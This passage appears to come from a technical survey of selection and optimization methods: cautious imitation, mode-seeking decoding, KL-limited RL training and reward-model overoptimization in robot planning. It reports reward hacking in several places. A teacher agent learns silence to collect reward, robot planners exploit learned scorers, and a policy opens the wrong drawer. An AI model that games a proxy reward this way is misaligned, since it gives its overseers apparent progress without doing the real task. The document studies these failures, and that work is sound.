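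The training treats everything the expert does as safe and everything the learner does as unsafe. Vishwakarma and colleagues warn that it may therefore rule out safe behavior that the expert rarely showed. For example, if the expert never needed to use the shoulder of the road, the demonstrations would contain no evidence that a broken-down car should stop there.

### Asking the demonstrator

An imitator that is unsure what a person would do can also ask for help. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator that keeps multiple models of the demonstrator, all of which fit past behavior well enough. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks for help with the remaining probability.

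For example, suppose three models give a driver a 70%, 60% and 20% chance of braking, and a 30%, 40% and 80% chance of continuing. The imitator brakes 20% of the time, continues 30% of the time, and asks the other half of the time. If any remaining model gives an action zero probability, the imitator won't take it without asking. This protects the imitator from acting on the quantilizer section's hypothesis that people will suddenly start maximizing reward, as long as the models it considers include an accurate one.

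Cohen and colleagues proved that the imitator asks for help less and less often, and that events that are extremely unlikely when the demonstrator acts remain unlikely when the imitator acts. They illustrated the method with a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. Over 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

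The guarantee is much weaker than that result suggests. In the restaurant example, with equal starting weights for all models, the upper limit on an event's probability falls below 1 only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the event is less than about e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). The proof also requires one of the imitator's models to match the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen and colleagues consider unrealistic in many settings.

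Asking is also harder on a highway than in a travel agency, because a car moving at 30 meters per second covers 60 meters while its driver takes two seconds to answer. The car could begin a fallback maneuver while it waits, but frequent emergency braking would be uncomfortable and unlike human driving. And if the car asks how closely to follow the vehicle ahead, the driver will still choose a gap of 1.5 seconds.

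## Base-model likelihood: the most probable translation

A German sentence usually has many acceptable English translations, so a program that has ruled out the wrong ones still has to choose. For years, the standard tie-breaker was to pick the translation with the highest probability under the program's own model. A planner could break ties the same way with any model of ordinary behavior. But the most probable output can be very unlike normal behavior, even though the rule sounds cautious because it favors what people normally do.

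### Probable and typical

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability that depends on the text so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these numbers, including the one for the marker that ends the text:

P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × … × P(end | all the tokens).

If the tokens of "The dog is asleep." and its end marker have probabilities of 0.5, 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.95, the sentence's probability is their product, about 9%. If "sleeping" is twice as likely as "asleep" and the other probabilities stay the same, "The dog is sleeping." has a probability of about 18%. The logarithm of a text's probability is its *log-likelihood*.

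*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) explains that a program that draws each token with the probability the model assigns it will produce each text with a probability equal to the product of its token probabilities. Searching for the single most probable text, called the *mode*, gives very different results.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most likely sequence of 100 tosses (the mode) is all heads, because heads is more likely on every toss. Its probability is 0.6¹⁰⁰, or about 6.5 in 10²³. Any particular sequence with 60 heads is about 11 million times less likely, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such sequences, and together they have a probability of 8%. About 97% of the time, the number of heads is between 50 and 70, so a typical sequence has many tails, unlike the mode.

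A rule that always returned the all-heads sequence would have a density ratio of 1.5 × 10²² and a KL divergence of 51 nats from ordinary tosses, compared with less than 5 nats for best-of-256. Any other fixed sequence would have a higher ratio, so choosing the mode is the mildest way of always giving the same answer, but it is still extremely strong selection when outputs are long.

Finding the mode is also difficult. *Greedy decoding* takes the most likely token at each step, but this can miss the mode. Suppose a translation starts with "The" 60% of the time and "A" 40% of the time. If "The" leads to three equally likely sentences and "A" to only one, greedy decoding starts with "The" and produces a sentence with a probability of 20%, though the sentence starting with "A" has a probability of 40%. *Beam search* keeps several partial texts at each step, which helps but can still miss the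 mode.

### The empty translation

In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found a way to search that guarantees finding a model's most probable translation. Adding a token can only lower a text's probability, so their program could abandon a partial translation as soon as its probability fell below that of the best complete translation found so far. They ran it on 2,169 English news sentences with an English-to-German model. BLEU, in the table, measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

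| Search method | BLEU | Missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search with 10 candidates | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Even with the best model tested, this was true for 25.8% of the sentences. Beam search had worked well only because it usually failed to find the most probable translation.

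If each token of a good 20-token translation has a probability of 0.6, the whole translation has a probability of about 1 in 27,000. An empty translation needs only one unlikely event, an immediate end marker. If that has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the empty translation is more probable than the good one, even though a random draw would almost never produce it. Longer sentences widen the gap, and the most probable translation was empty for almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens.

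Stahlberg and Byrne then in effect added a filter by requiring each translation to be longer than a quarter of the original. This removed the worst outcome, but the most probable translations were now among the shortest still allowed, clustering between 0.3 and 0.5 times the original's length. Dividing each log-likelihood by the number of tokens corrected the lengths, but on about half of the test sentences, exact search with this correction still scored slightly below ordinary beam search (36.4 against 37.0).

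They saw the empty translations as a serious fault in the model. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attributed much of the problem to searching for the mode, the single most probable translation. They drew 1,000 random translations per sentence from models that translated between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. For sentences similar to the training data, the distinct translations in each set together covered 16% to 58% of the total probability on average. For less familiar text in Nepali and Sinhala, they covered less than 1%. Because the probability is spread so thinly, the mode represents little of what the model has learned.

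Translations drawn at random matched human ones fairly well in length and word choice, while beam search output was usually too short. Some sentences got at least one empty translation, but even for those sentences, only about 1.2 in 1,000 draws were empty.

Randomly drawn translations were still worse on average than those from beam search. Eikema and Aziz therefore tried *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, which draws a set of translations and returns the one most similar, on average, to the others. With 30 draws, this scored about the same as beam search overall and better when translating from English into Nepali or Sinhala. An empty translation is very unlikely to be chosen, because it resembles none of the others. The method is similar to AlphaCode's grouping by behavior. Because it can only return a translation the model drew, using 30 draws makes no translation more than 30 times as likely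 as it would be in a single random draw.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, showed that even a perfect model's mode, its most probable output, can be useless. If one training example in 10,000 has a blank where the translation should be, an accurate model gives blanks a probability of 1 in 10,000, which is higher than the probability of any single translation of a long sentence. Using exact search, they also found degenerate modes in versions of LLaMA-7B, a general-purpose language model. The modes improved when they fixed the output length in advance. Such conditioning is again a filter, and it excludes only the kinds of bad output its designer has thought of.

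### How much to favor likely answers

According to Aboulalaâ, beam search, which looks for the most probable output, had largely disappeared from conversational systems by 2026, and most of them now draw each token at random after discarding the least likely ones. *Beyond Tokens* (2026) reports that decoding for the highest probability often makes text repetitive and unnatural, although greedy decoding remains common. Greedy decoding may do less harm on narrow tasks. On a constrained puzzle, *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) found no cases in which a model gave a better answer a higher probability than its greedy one.

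On problems with a right answer, favoring likely texts can help a great deal. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, drew whole answers with probability proportional to D(y)^α, where D is the base model's distribution. At α = 1 this is ordinary sampling, and as α grows it approaches always picking the most likely answer. Their program writes some text, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, accepts or rejects the new version based on the two versions' likelihoods, and repeats. In their setup this takes about nine times as many tokens as writing one answer.

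With α = 4, a seven-billion-parameter math model did almost as well on math as a copy trained by reinforcement learning on math problems, and it did better than the copy on programming.

| Method | Math (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Favoring likely tokens, one at a time | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Favoring likely whole answers | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
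| Reinforcement learning on math | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Accuracy on the math test was highest at α = 4 and changed little for other values above 2. Karan and Du caution that maximizing likelihood outright may not give the best reasoning.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, proved exactly when a larger α helps. If P is the chance of a correct answer, then

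dP/dα = P(1 − P) × δ,

where δ is the average log-likelihood of correct answers minus that of incorrect ones, at the current α. For very large α, only the most probable correct answer and the most probable incorrect answer matter.

The two conditions can conflict. Suppose a model has 100 correct answers with a probability of 0.5% each, 4,900 wrong answers with 0.01% each, and one wrong answer with 1%. The chance of a correct answer rises from 50% at α = 1 to 94% at α = 2, because sharpening takes most of the probability away from the 4,900 unlikely wrong answers. It then falls to 86% at α = 4, 28% at α = 8 and 0.2% at α = 16, as probability concentrates on the single most likely answer, which is wrong. If that answer were harmful and a filter had missed it, gentle sharpening would look like an improvement, but strong sharpening would make the model give the harmful answer almost every time.

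On 20 math problems, Xiao and colleagues found that some did best at α = 16 and others at a lower value. Using α = 4 for every problem was on average 17 percentage points worse than using the best tested value for each, and using α = 2 was 13 points worse. Their method adjusts α for each question according to whether the more likely answers also agree with one another. It beat a fixed α, but it could still go wrong when most of the answers share a mistake.

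### Comparing texts of different lengths

A simpler method is to generate several complete answers and return the one with the highest log-likelihood. This is best-of-n with the base model as its own judge, so the usual ceiling of n applies. Log-likelihood isn't a very good way to rank answers. In *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026), ranking them by how certain the model was about each next token did better in all twelve comparisons, though by modest margins. Both rankings did much worse than methods that repeatedly rewrite an answer, such as Karan and Du's.

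One difficulty is that likelihood depends on length. *LBR* (2026) describes systems that recommend products by comparing the log-likelihoods of their names, and these systems favor products with short names. Dividing by length doesn't fix this, because it treats every token as equally informative, even though some tokens are almost certain given the earlier ones.

Dividing by length can reverse the bias in longer texts, because a model usually becomes more confident as it goes on. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) measured a rise in average log-probability of about 0.15 for every ten tokens after the twentieth. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) also found that longer responses had higher averages because of their predictable endings. If the first 20 tokens of an answer have a log-probability of −1 each and later tokens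 −0.5, a 20-token answer has a total of −20 and an average of −1, while a 100-token answer has a total of −60 and an average of −0.6. The total then favors the short answer and the average favors the long one, regardless of which is better.

For a safety filter, the bias toward short texts may be the more worrying of the two. A check for mistranslated words would pass a medicine leaflet that omitted the warnings, and the omission can raise the leaflet's total log-likelihood. Choosing the most likely plan tends to screen out bizarre plans that slip through a filter, but it can favor bland and incomplete ones.

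### What a KL limit leaves open

Developers of language models more often use likelihood as a restraint. They train a model to earn reward while limiting its KL divergence from a base model that only predicts text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Cohen and colleagues, examines whether this limit also keeps the trained model's behavior close to that of the people the base model learned to predict.

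An agent can stay close to an imitator of people without staying close to the people themselves, because KL divergence is asymmetric. Suppose people never press a certain button, and the imitator presses it 1% of the time. The people's divergence from the imitator is only 0.01 nats, so training hardly penalizes the mistake. An agent that also presses the button 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people.

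A careful imitator has to make mistakes like this. As the discussion of quantilizers explained, it can't exclude the possibility that people behave normally until some new event and then maximize reward. The less extra description this behavior needs, the less KL divergence it requires. The description has to cover the event, the reward, how much reward to aim for, and a general search procedure, each of which can be described briefly.

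The penalty for switching to the new behavior doesn't depend on how long the behavior lasts or how harmful it is. If an agent's total limit allows the switch, it can maximize reward for the rest of its existence. A per-action limit that looks tiny could easily add up to a large enough total. New events are also hard to avoid in practice. Cohen and colleagues mention self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

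They don't conclude that another measure of distance would be better. With a limit of 0.01 on total variation distance, for instance, an agent could carry out its favorite plan 1% of the time even if the base model gave that plan no probability, whereas a KL limit would at least rule the plan out.

### The silent teacher

To see whether any of this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. The language model Mixtral played the student and was also the base model. A second program rated how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent's reward was the sum of these ratings over a 256-token conversation. The researchers designed the agent so that its total KL divergence over a conversation could not exceed a set budget.

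With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then sent empty replies, which count as neutral, so the agent earned 0.5 for each one. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more empty replies. With 10 nats, it used most of its budget trying to keep the conversation silent but couldn't do so completely.

Silence added little divergence because a language model continues patterns. The model assigns a low probability to a teacher ignoring a student once, but after several silent turns it assigns a high probability to another. For example, if each of the first three silent replies adds 4 nats and each later one adds 0.05, 50 silent replies add only about 14 nats in total. When Cohen and colleagues made the conversations longer without changing the total budget, the share of silent replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose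 with a budget of 20. They therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

A budget of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the base model does once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep silent after a student wrote, "I didn't want to bother you." So the agent probably differed more from real teachers than from the base model that imitated them. The language model GPT-3.5-turbo chose the base model's conversations over the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time, and over the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

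The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows an agent exploiting a base model's tolerance for simple behavior, but staying silent is itself simple, so the result can't confirm that reward-maximizing strategies in general are simple enough for a base model to tolerate. Mixtral is also an old model and not an ideal Bayesian predictor.

### Asking instead of guessing, and some objections

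As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the agent's divergence from the cautious imitator described in the discussion of driving, which gives each action the lowest probability that any of its credible models assigns. If one of those models is accurate, that probability is never higher than the demonstrator's. The agent's divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so keeping the first within a budget also keeps the second within it and rules out any action the demonstrator would never take.

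The drawback is that the agent must sometimes stop and ask. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of different models might approximate the ideal imitator, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the collection might leave out the model that matters.

In a LessWrong discussion of Cohen and colleagues' work, one commenter objected that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what people can't. Another replied that anyone who can extrapolate from past rewards to new situations can probably extrapolate normal behavior too. A third thought that rewards extrapolate further, since a person could sensibly reward an AI for curing malaria even if no person would have taken the steps that led to the cure. This is a real drawback, and Cohen and colleagues accept it because they aim for decent superhuman performance without catastrophe, not the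 best performance possible.

In *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, another forum discussion, a commenter suspected that a KL limit mainly keeps sentences natural and does little to restrain plans, so a model could still write beautiful paragraphs in favor of cheating. The arithmetic supports this. Turning a decision that the base model makes 1% of the time into a certainty adds 4.6 nats of divergence, and continuing as the base model would after that decision adds none. A thousand-token plan with an average divergence of 0.01 nats per token can include two such decisions.

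*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) builds caution into the reward model instead, training it to give low scores where it might otherwise score too high. A KL penalty greatly improved training with an ordinary reward model but made it worse with the pessimistic one. This approach makes likelihood unnecessary as a restraint only if the reward model is pessimistic about every kind of plan the agent might find.

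### Maximizing, sampling or setting a floor

Likelihood works worst as a score to maximize. Choosing the most probable plan that passes the filter does not usefully limit the density ratio of a long plan, and the translation experiments show what kinds of output this method tends to select.

Sampling from the base model until a plan passes is much safer, because it adds no selection beyond the filter's, but it produces lower-quality plans. In Aboulalaâ's example, a model's implausible tokens have a combined probability of 3% at each step. A 500-token text is then almost certain to contain at least one, and everything after it builds on the mistake.

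This is why chatbots use a floor. *Top-p sampling* keeps the likeliest tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9, then draws only from those. This makes a token at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times as likely at each step, but over 500 steps a whole sequence could in principle become about 10²³ times as likely. A floor at each step also can't stop a pattern that becomes likely once it has begun, so after the teacher's first few silent replies, further silence would easily pass the floor.

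A floor on the probability of whole texts favors short ones. With the earlier numbers, a floor of 1 in 20,000 would exclude the good translation and keep the empty one. A floor makes more sense for *kinds* of plan, such as "answer the student" or "say nothing." Suppose it admits only kinds that make up at least one in 1,000 ordinary plans. A selector could then always choose the kind it ranks highest and draw a plan of that kind from the base model, and no plan would become more than 1,000 times as likely as under the base model. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 gives the same guarantee, even though the choice among kinds here is hard selection. The floor would also exclude Cohen and colleagues' reward-maximizing behavior if the imitator gave it a probability of one in a million, though someone would have to define the kinds so that no common kind included this behavior.

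Agents that learn from recorded behavior already use likelihood floors on single actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a standard algorithm that reached only 24.7% of the best possible value because it kept choosing actions that were rare in the data and whose value it overestimated. A likelihood floor removes such actions before the agent maximizes estimated value. But when the recorded behavior was already good, cautious methods of this kind could do worse than plain imitation.

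## Ranking robot plans by learned human preferences: opening a drawer

A robot arm that has learned to open a drawer by copying demonstrations can do better if it tries variations on its plan in a simulator and favors the ones with the best results. Rules for scoring those results are often hard to write by hand, so developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of recordings, much as they do for chatbots. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) measured what happens when a planner searches for plans that such a model scores highly.

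The planner has no explicit safety filter. It considers only variations on what a policy cloned from demonstrations would do. Like a safety filter, this restriction excludes most bizarre plans and leaves many others to choose from, but the planner doesn't check any of them for harm.

### 256 variations on one plan

The planner uses a method called *Model Predictive Path Integral control* (MPPI). It repeats these steps 150 times per attempt:

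1. The cloned policy proposes the next 20 actions.
2. The planner makes 256 copies of this plan and adds random noise to each one.
3. A simulator predicts what each copy would do, and the scorer adds up its scores over the 20 steps.
4. The planner gives each copy a weight proportional to exp(score/λ).
5. The robot carries out the first action of the weighted average of all the copies.

The *temperature* λ sets how strongly the planner favors higher-scoring plans. It is the inverse of β in the usual formula for soft selection. At λ = 3, which Bakshi and Bose call gentle search, a plan that scores 0.1 points higher than another gets about 3% more weight. At λ = 0.01, their hard search, it gets 22,000 times the weight. If λ is extremely large, all the copies get equal weight regardless of score.

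The scorer is a small neural network trained on pairs of short recordings. It learns scores for which

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(score of B − score of A)).

If the person can't tell which is better, the target is ½, so training pulls the two scores together. The recordings came from 10 scripted demonstrations and 100 runs of the cloned policy with varying amounts of noise. A program labeled up to 2,000 pairs, and its labels matched the true ranking on 86–88% of them. Each of the two researchers also labeled 300 pairs without knowing the right answers. One called 55 pairs ties and chose correctly in 97.6% of the rest.

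### Harder search, closed drawer

The main experiments used the exact simulator for planning, so errors in predicting the arm's movements can't explain the failures. In the table, the return is the task's total true reward over an attempt, and the perfect scorer is the true reward itself.

| How the robot chose its actions | Average return | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy alone | 898 | 10 of 10 |
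| Equal weights (no search) | 852 | 10 of 10 |
| Perfect scorer, hard search | 1,090 | 10 of 10 |
| 500 synthetic labels, gentle search | 707 | 18 of 20 |
| 500 synthetic labels, hard search | 504 | 11 of 20 |
| 300 human labels, gentle search | 851 | 20 of 20 |
| 300 human labels, hard search | 216 | 0 of 20 |

Searching harder helps when the score is right, but with the learned scorers it did worse than not searching at all. Combining both researchers' labels, 500 pairs in total, didn't help. With 2,000 synthetic labels, hard search became safe on the drawer and raised the return to 948, but on a second task, sliding a plate, it still cut the return from 977 to 319. Human labels aren't always worse than synthetic ones. On the plate task, hard search achieved a return of 1,066 with 300 human labels, compared with 499 with synthetic labels for the same pairs.

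The robot failed in two ways. With synthetic labels, the arm sometimes parked in a corner of the workspace that no recording had covered and that the scorer rated highly. With human labels, it pulled about 10 centimeters short of the handle. The scorer's estimate for the whole attempt rose as the true return fell with synthetic labels, but with human labels the estimate fell too. This suggests that in the second case the robot kept choosing plans that looked good in advance and then turned out worse, which would be the winner's curse repeated at every step. Bakshi and Bose present this as an interpretation and did not prove it.

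### The pairs a person couldn't tell apart

The scorer trained on human labels did best in the study on the usual test, accuracy on pairs held out of training. It scored 97%, compared with 88% for the scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels. Bakshi and Bose traced the human-label scorer's failure to the 55 ties by retraining it on different versions of the same 300 pairs.

| Training labels | Drawer opened under hard search |
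|---|---|
| The person's choices, with 55 ties | 0 of 20 |
| All 300 pairs in their true order | 6 of 10 |
| The same, without 55 randomly chosen pairs | 6 of 10 |
| The same, without the 55 ties | Never |

The difference arose because the scorer wasn't given the order of the close pairs. Loss of data doesn't explain it, since the last two versions contain the same number of pairs, and neither do mistaken labels, since every pair in the last version is in the right order. A tie-breaker has to compare close pairs because all 256 candidates are variations on one plan. Held-out accuracy can't reveal the problem if it counts only pairs for which the person made a choice.

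The scorer trained on 500 synthetic labels had a similar weakness. Despite its 88% accuracy, its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns of the planner's own candidates. A scorer for a simulated hopping robot did much worse on its labeled data, but its scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the true returns of its planner's candidates.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, found the same kind of gap in Robometer, a general-purpose reward model that scores camera images of robots at work. They used it to train a policy to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Robometer ranked successes above failures 85% of the time, but above attempts that opened the wrong drawer only 54% of the time. The overall accuracy was high because most failures accomplished little and were easy to recognize.

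Training raised the success rate from 17% to 27%, but it also raised the rate of opening only the wrong drawer from 14% to 25%. A developer who watched only the success rate would have seen steady improvement, and a collision filter would have passed both outcomes. Luo and colleagues explain that an outcome becomes more common if it scores higher on average than the outcomes it can replace. They used this rule to correctly predict which of three block-stacking setups would go wrong. In that setup, training raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong block from 20% to 69%.

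### How far a planner can trust its score

Bakshi and Bose derived a limit on how misleading a score can be. Let J be a plan's true return, Ĵ its score, and e = Ĵ − J the scorer's error. Let w be the plan's density ratio, here its weight divided by the equal share of 1/256. Compared with equal weights, the true gain from selection is the average of (w − 1) × J over the 256 candidates, and the estimated gain is the average of (w − 1) × Ĵ. Subtracting one from the other gives

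estimated gain − true gain = average of (w − 1) × e.

Since w − 1 averages to zero, subtracting the same amount from every error changes nothing. A scorer that overrates all the plans equally therefore does no harm. After subtracting the mean error, one can apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root-mean-squares:

|estimated gain − true gain| ≤ σₑ × s, where s = √(average of (w − 1)²).

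Here σₑ is the standard deviation of the scorer's errors across the candidates, and s measures how far the planner has moved from equal weights. s² is the *chi-squared divergence*, an alternative to KL divergence that penalizes large density ratios much more heavily. The gap equals the limit when the scorer overrates each plan in proportion to its extra weight, so the limit can't be any tighter.

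If the planner spreads its weight evenly over the best k of N plans, then s = √(N/k − 1). So s is 1 when the planner uses the top half of the plans and about 16 when it uses only the best of 256.

A cautious planner would maximize the gain it can guarantee, which is the estimated gain minus σₑ × s. The best weights for this are

w = max(0, (Ĵ − c)/λ),

with c chosen so that the weights average 1. This has the same form as the selection rule that Huang and colleagues designed for language models. As the planner moves further from equal weights, each extra unit of distance adds λ × s to the estimated gain and σₑ to the possible error. It should therefore stop when

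λ × s = σₑ.

At the start, the left side equals the standard deviation of the scores. If the errors vary at least as much as the scores do, even the first step isn't worth the risk, and the planner shouldn't search at all.

For example, suppose the scores of the 256 plans are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and σₑ is 0.8. The correlation between score and true return is then 0.6.

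| Rule | Distance s | Estimated gain | Largest possible error | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chi-squared rule, stopped at λ × s = σₑ | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| Equal weights on the top half | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Top scorer only | 16 | 2.8 | 12.8 | −9.9 |

Under the chi-squared rule, the best-scoring plan gets only about four times its equal share. The third row corresponds to a quantilizer with q = 0.5, which just breaks even. Quantilizers are optimal for a different worst case, in which the designer knows the average hidden cost but not how much the errors vary.

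Hard search often does better than its guarantee. Bakshi and Bose compared the rules at 2,042 states in 13 settings, giving the cautious rule the true value of σₑ. The cautious rule never lost, and its average gain ranged from 0.05 to 0.53 standard deviations across settings. Hard search gained more on average in ten of the 13 settings, but at its worst states it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations. A planner that makes 150 choices per attempt has many chances to reach a state like that.

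The guarantee covers only the choice among 20-step plans. On the plate task, hard search chose plans that were better than average over those 20 steps, but the return still fell because of what happened later. The planner also carries out an average of the plans, which could be worse than the individual plans. In practice, the average was only slightly worse, by at most 0.15 standard deviations.

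*Correlated Proxies* (2024) had already proved that a chi-squared penalty can protect the true reward when a policy trains on an imperfect one. Its version of the penalty compares how often the new policy and a trusted policy visit each situation. In its experiments, the chi-squared penalty often led to higher true reward than a KL penalty and was less sensitive to the strength chosen.

The weighting formula doesn't help much unless the planner also stops at the right point. With λ fixed at 0.01, the planner using chi-squared weights opened the drawer in 5 of 10 runs with synthetic labels and in none with human labels.

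### Calibrating on the planner's own plans

To use the stopping rule, the planner needs an estimate of σₑ. Estimating it from the disagreement among several scorers can give too low a value, because scorers trained on the same labels share their mistakes. In these experiments, the disagreement among five scorers understated the error by a factor of up to 2.8.

Bakshi and Bose instead have a judge rank 100 pairs of the planner's own candidates. If the scorer puts a share c of them in the same order, its estimated correlation with true return is

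ρ = sin(π × (c − ½)),

and σₑ is √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the scores. Agreement on 70 pairs gives ρ = 0.59 and a σₑ of 0.81 standard deviations, close to the example in the table. If the scorer agrees on 50 pairs or fewer, the planner doesn't search.

A hundred pairs is a small sample, and a scorer that ordered pairs at random would have a 46% chance of agreeing on more than 50 of them. The researchers found that a more cautious estimate of c reduced the losses but also some of the gains.

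With the true return as the judge, they repeated the calibration five times for each task and set of labels. The robot succeeded in all 50 runs each time. Its average return was 840 on the drawer with synthetic labels, 852 with human labels, and 959 on the plate task. Hard search with the same five synthetic-label scorers got 611 on the drawer and 351 on the plate.

But the cloned policy alone got 898 and 1,111, and equal weights got 852 and 1,051. On these two tasks, the selector added nothing useful, and calibration prevented harm mainly by limiting the search. With human labels, it turned the search off. The calibrated rule beat the cloned policy on the hopping robot, with a return of 539 against 502.

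Better labels helped more. Bakshi and Bose trained a scorer on 250 pairs, used it to plan, and collected another 250 labels on the resulting recordings. Hard search then opened the drawer in 8 of 10 runs, with a return of 834. When they also used five scorers and subtracted one standard deviation of the five scores from the average, the robot opened the drawer in every run and the return rose to 975, higher than the cloned policy's.

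### When the judge has the same blind spot

A deployed robot would need a person to judge the 100 pairs, because it has no access to the true return. When the person whose labels had trained the scorer also did the calibration, the robot searched too hard and opened the drawer in 5 of 10 runs. When the other researcher judged the pairs, it barely searched and opened the drawer in all 10.

Part of the problem was that both people called about 70% of the pairs ties. The roughly 30 comparisons left were fairly easy, so the scorer looked better on them than it was. After a correction for the number of ties, the first person's judgments led to 10 successes in 10 runs.

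A bias shared by the judge and the scorer is harder to correct than random mistakes by the judge. Random mistakes make the scorer appear less accurate than it is, so the planner searches more cautiously, while a shared bias makes the scorer appear more accurate than it is. For instance, a person watching the video might not notice that the gripper has missed the handle, and might prefer whichever arm pulls more smoothly. A scorer trained on that person's choices would learn the same preference, and the person would later confirm its rankings. An independent judge or a direct measurement of how far the drawer moved could expose the mistake.

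As with best-of-n, calibration can also miss rare disasters, because counting correct rankings measures how often the scorer is wrong and not how much harm its mistakes would do. Suppose one candidate in 256 has a hidden harm of 100 standard deviations. That candidate alone would raise σₑ above 6, and the rule would forbid any search. But it would usually affect at most one of the 100 comparisons.

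A safety filter should catch such plans. If a designer added one, the derivation and the calibration would apply to the plans that passed.

### A window, and best-of-n again

Search against a learned scorer sometimes helps. On a window-opening task, equal weights gave a return of 295, and hard search raised it to between 375 and 392 for every number of labels tested. Random noise damaged the plans less on this task than on the others. It lowered return by about 0.33 standard deviations, while selection raised it by 0.7 to 1.0. On the other tasks, noise lowered return by 0.7 to 2.2 standard deviations, and selection with a learned scorer recovered only part of the loss.

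Bakshi and Bose also tested best-of-n, with noisy copies of the cloned policy's next action as the candidates. Taking a single noisy action at each step gave an average return of 755 on the drawer and 878 on the plate. With a scorer trained on 500 synthetic pairs, taking the best of 16 lowered the averages to 530 and 375. With 2,000 pairs, best-of-n beat a single noisy action at every n they tried. A perfect scorer restored the return to that of the cloned policy without noise.

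The ceiling of n multiplies over a sequence of choices, as a quantilizer's cap does. A modest n therefore protects much less when a robot selects at each of 150 steps than when a chatbot selects one complete answer.

### Why RoboMonkey reported gains

*RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) improved robots with the same basic method. It starts with OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot actions. At each step, it samples five actions from the model, fits a normal distribution to the proposed movements, and draws 16 candidates from it. A majority vote decides whether the gripper opens or closes. A seven-billion-parameter scorer then picks the best candidate.

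On four tasks with a real robot arm, the success rate rose from 35% to 60% (14 to 24 of 40 trials). On a simulated benchmark of long tasks, it rose from 49.8% to 56.5%.

Several differences could explain why selection helped here and hurt on the drawer. OpenVLA failed in most of the real-robot trials, so a good selector could improve the results a lot. On the drawer task, the cloned policy already succeeded every time, so even a perfect scorer in the best-of-n test could only undo the added noise.

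RoboMonkey's scorer also learned from 20 million comparisons instead of a few hundred. Kwok and colleagues had OpenVLA propose several actions for the same recorded situation and labeled whichever was closer to the demonstrator's action as better. The scorer was therefore trained on the kind of close comparisons it would face in use, and none were labeled "can't tell." It learned to give high scores to actions that resembled a demonstration, whereas the drawer scorer could give a high score to a corner that no one had visited.

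RoboMonkey's advantage was smaller in later tests. In *VeriSpace*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran it with eight candidates per step on four simulated tasks. It raised OpenVLA's average success rate by 3.5 percentage points and a stronger model's by 1.5. But on one task, placing a carrot on a plate, OpenVLA's success rate fell from 22% to 12%.

The scorer did much worse with a different source of candidates. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares RoboMonkey's lead author, paired it with the robot model π₀ and gave the robot deliberately difficult instructions. Adding the scorer cut the average success rate on four familiar tasks from 41.5% to 7.5%. Kwok and colleagues say this happened because the scorer had learned from OpenVLA's proposals, which differ from π₀'s, and because it judged single actions,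 while π₀ plans several at a time. This supports Bakshi and Bose's view that one should test a scorer on the candidates it will rank.

In *DiVeR*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a scorer on the successes and failures of the same policy that would later propose the candidates. In one simulated benchmark, the success rate rose from 83.5% with a single candidate to 89.3% with 32. They observed that the candidates differ mainly at a few critical moments, such as just before the robot grasps an object. Giving those moments more weight in training made the scorer more useful without any additional data.

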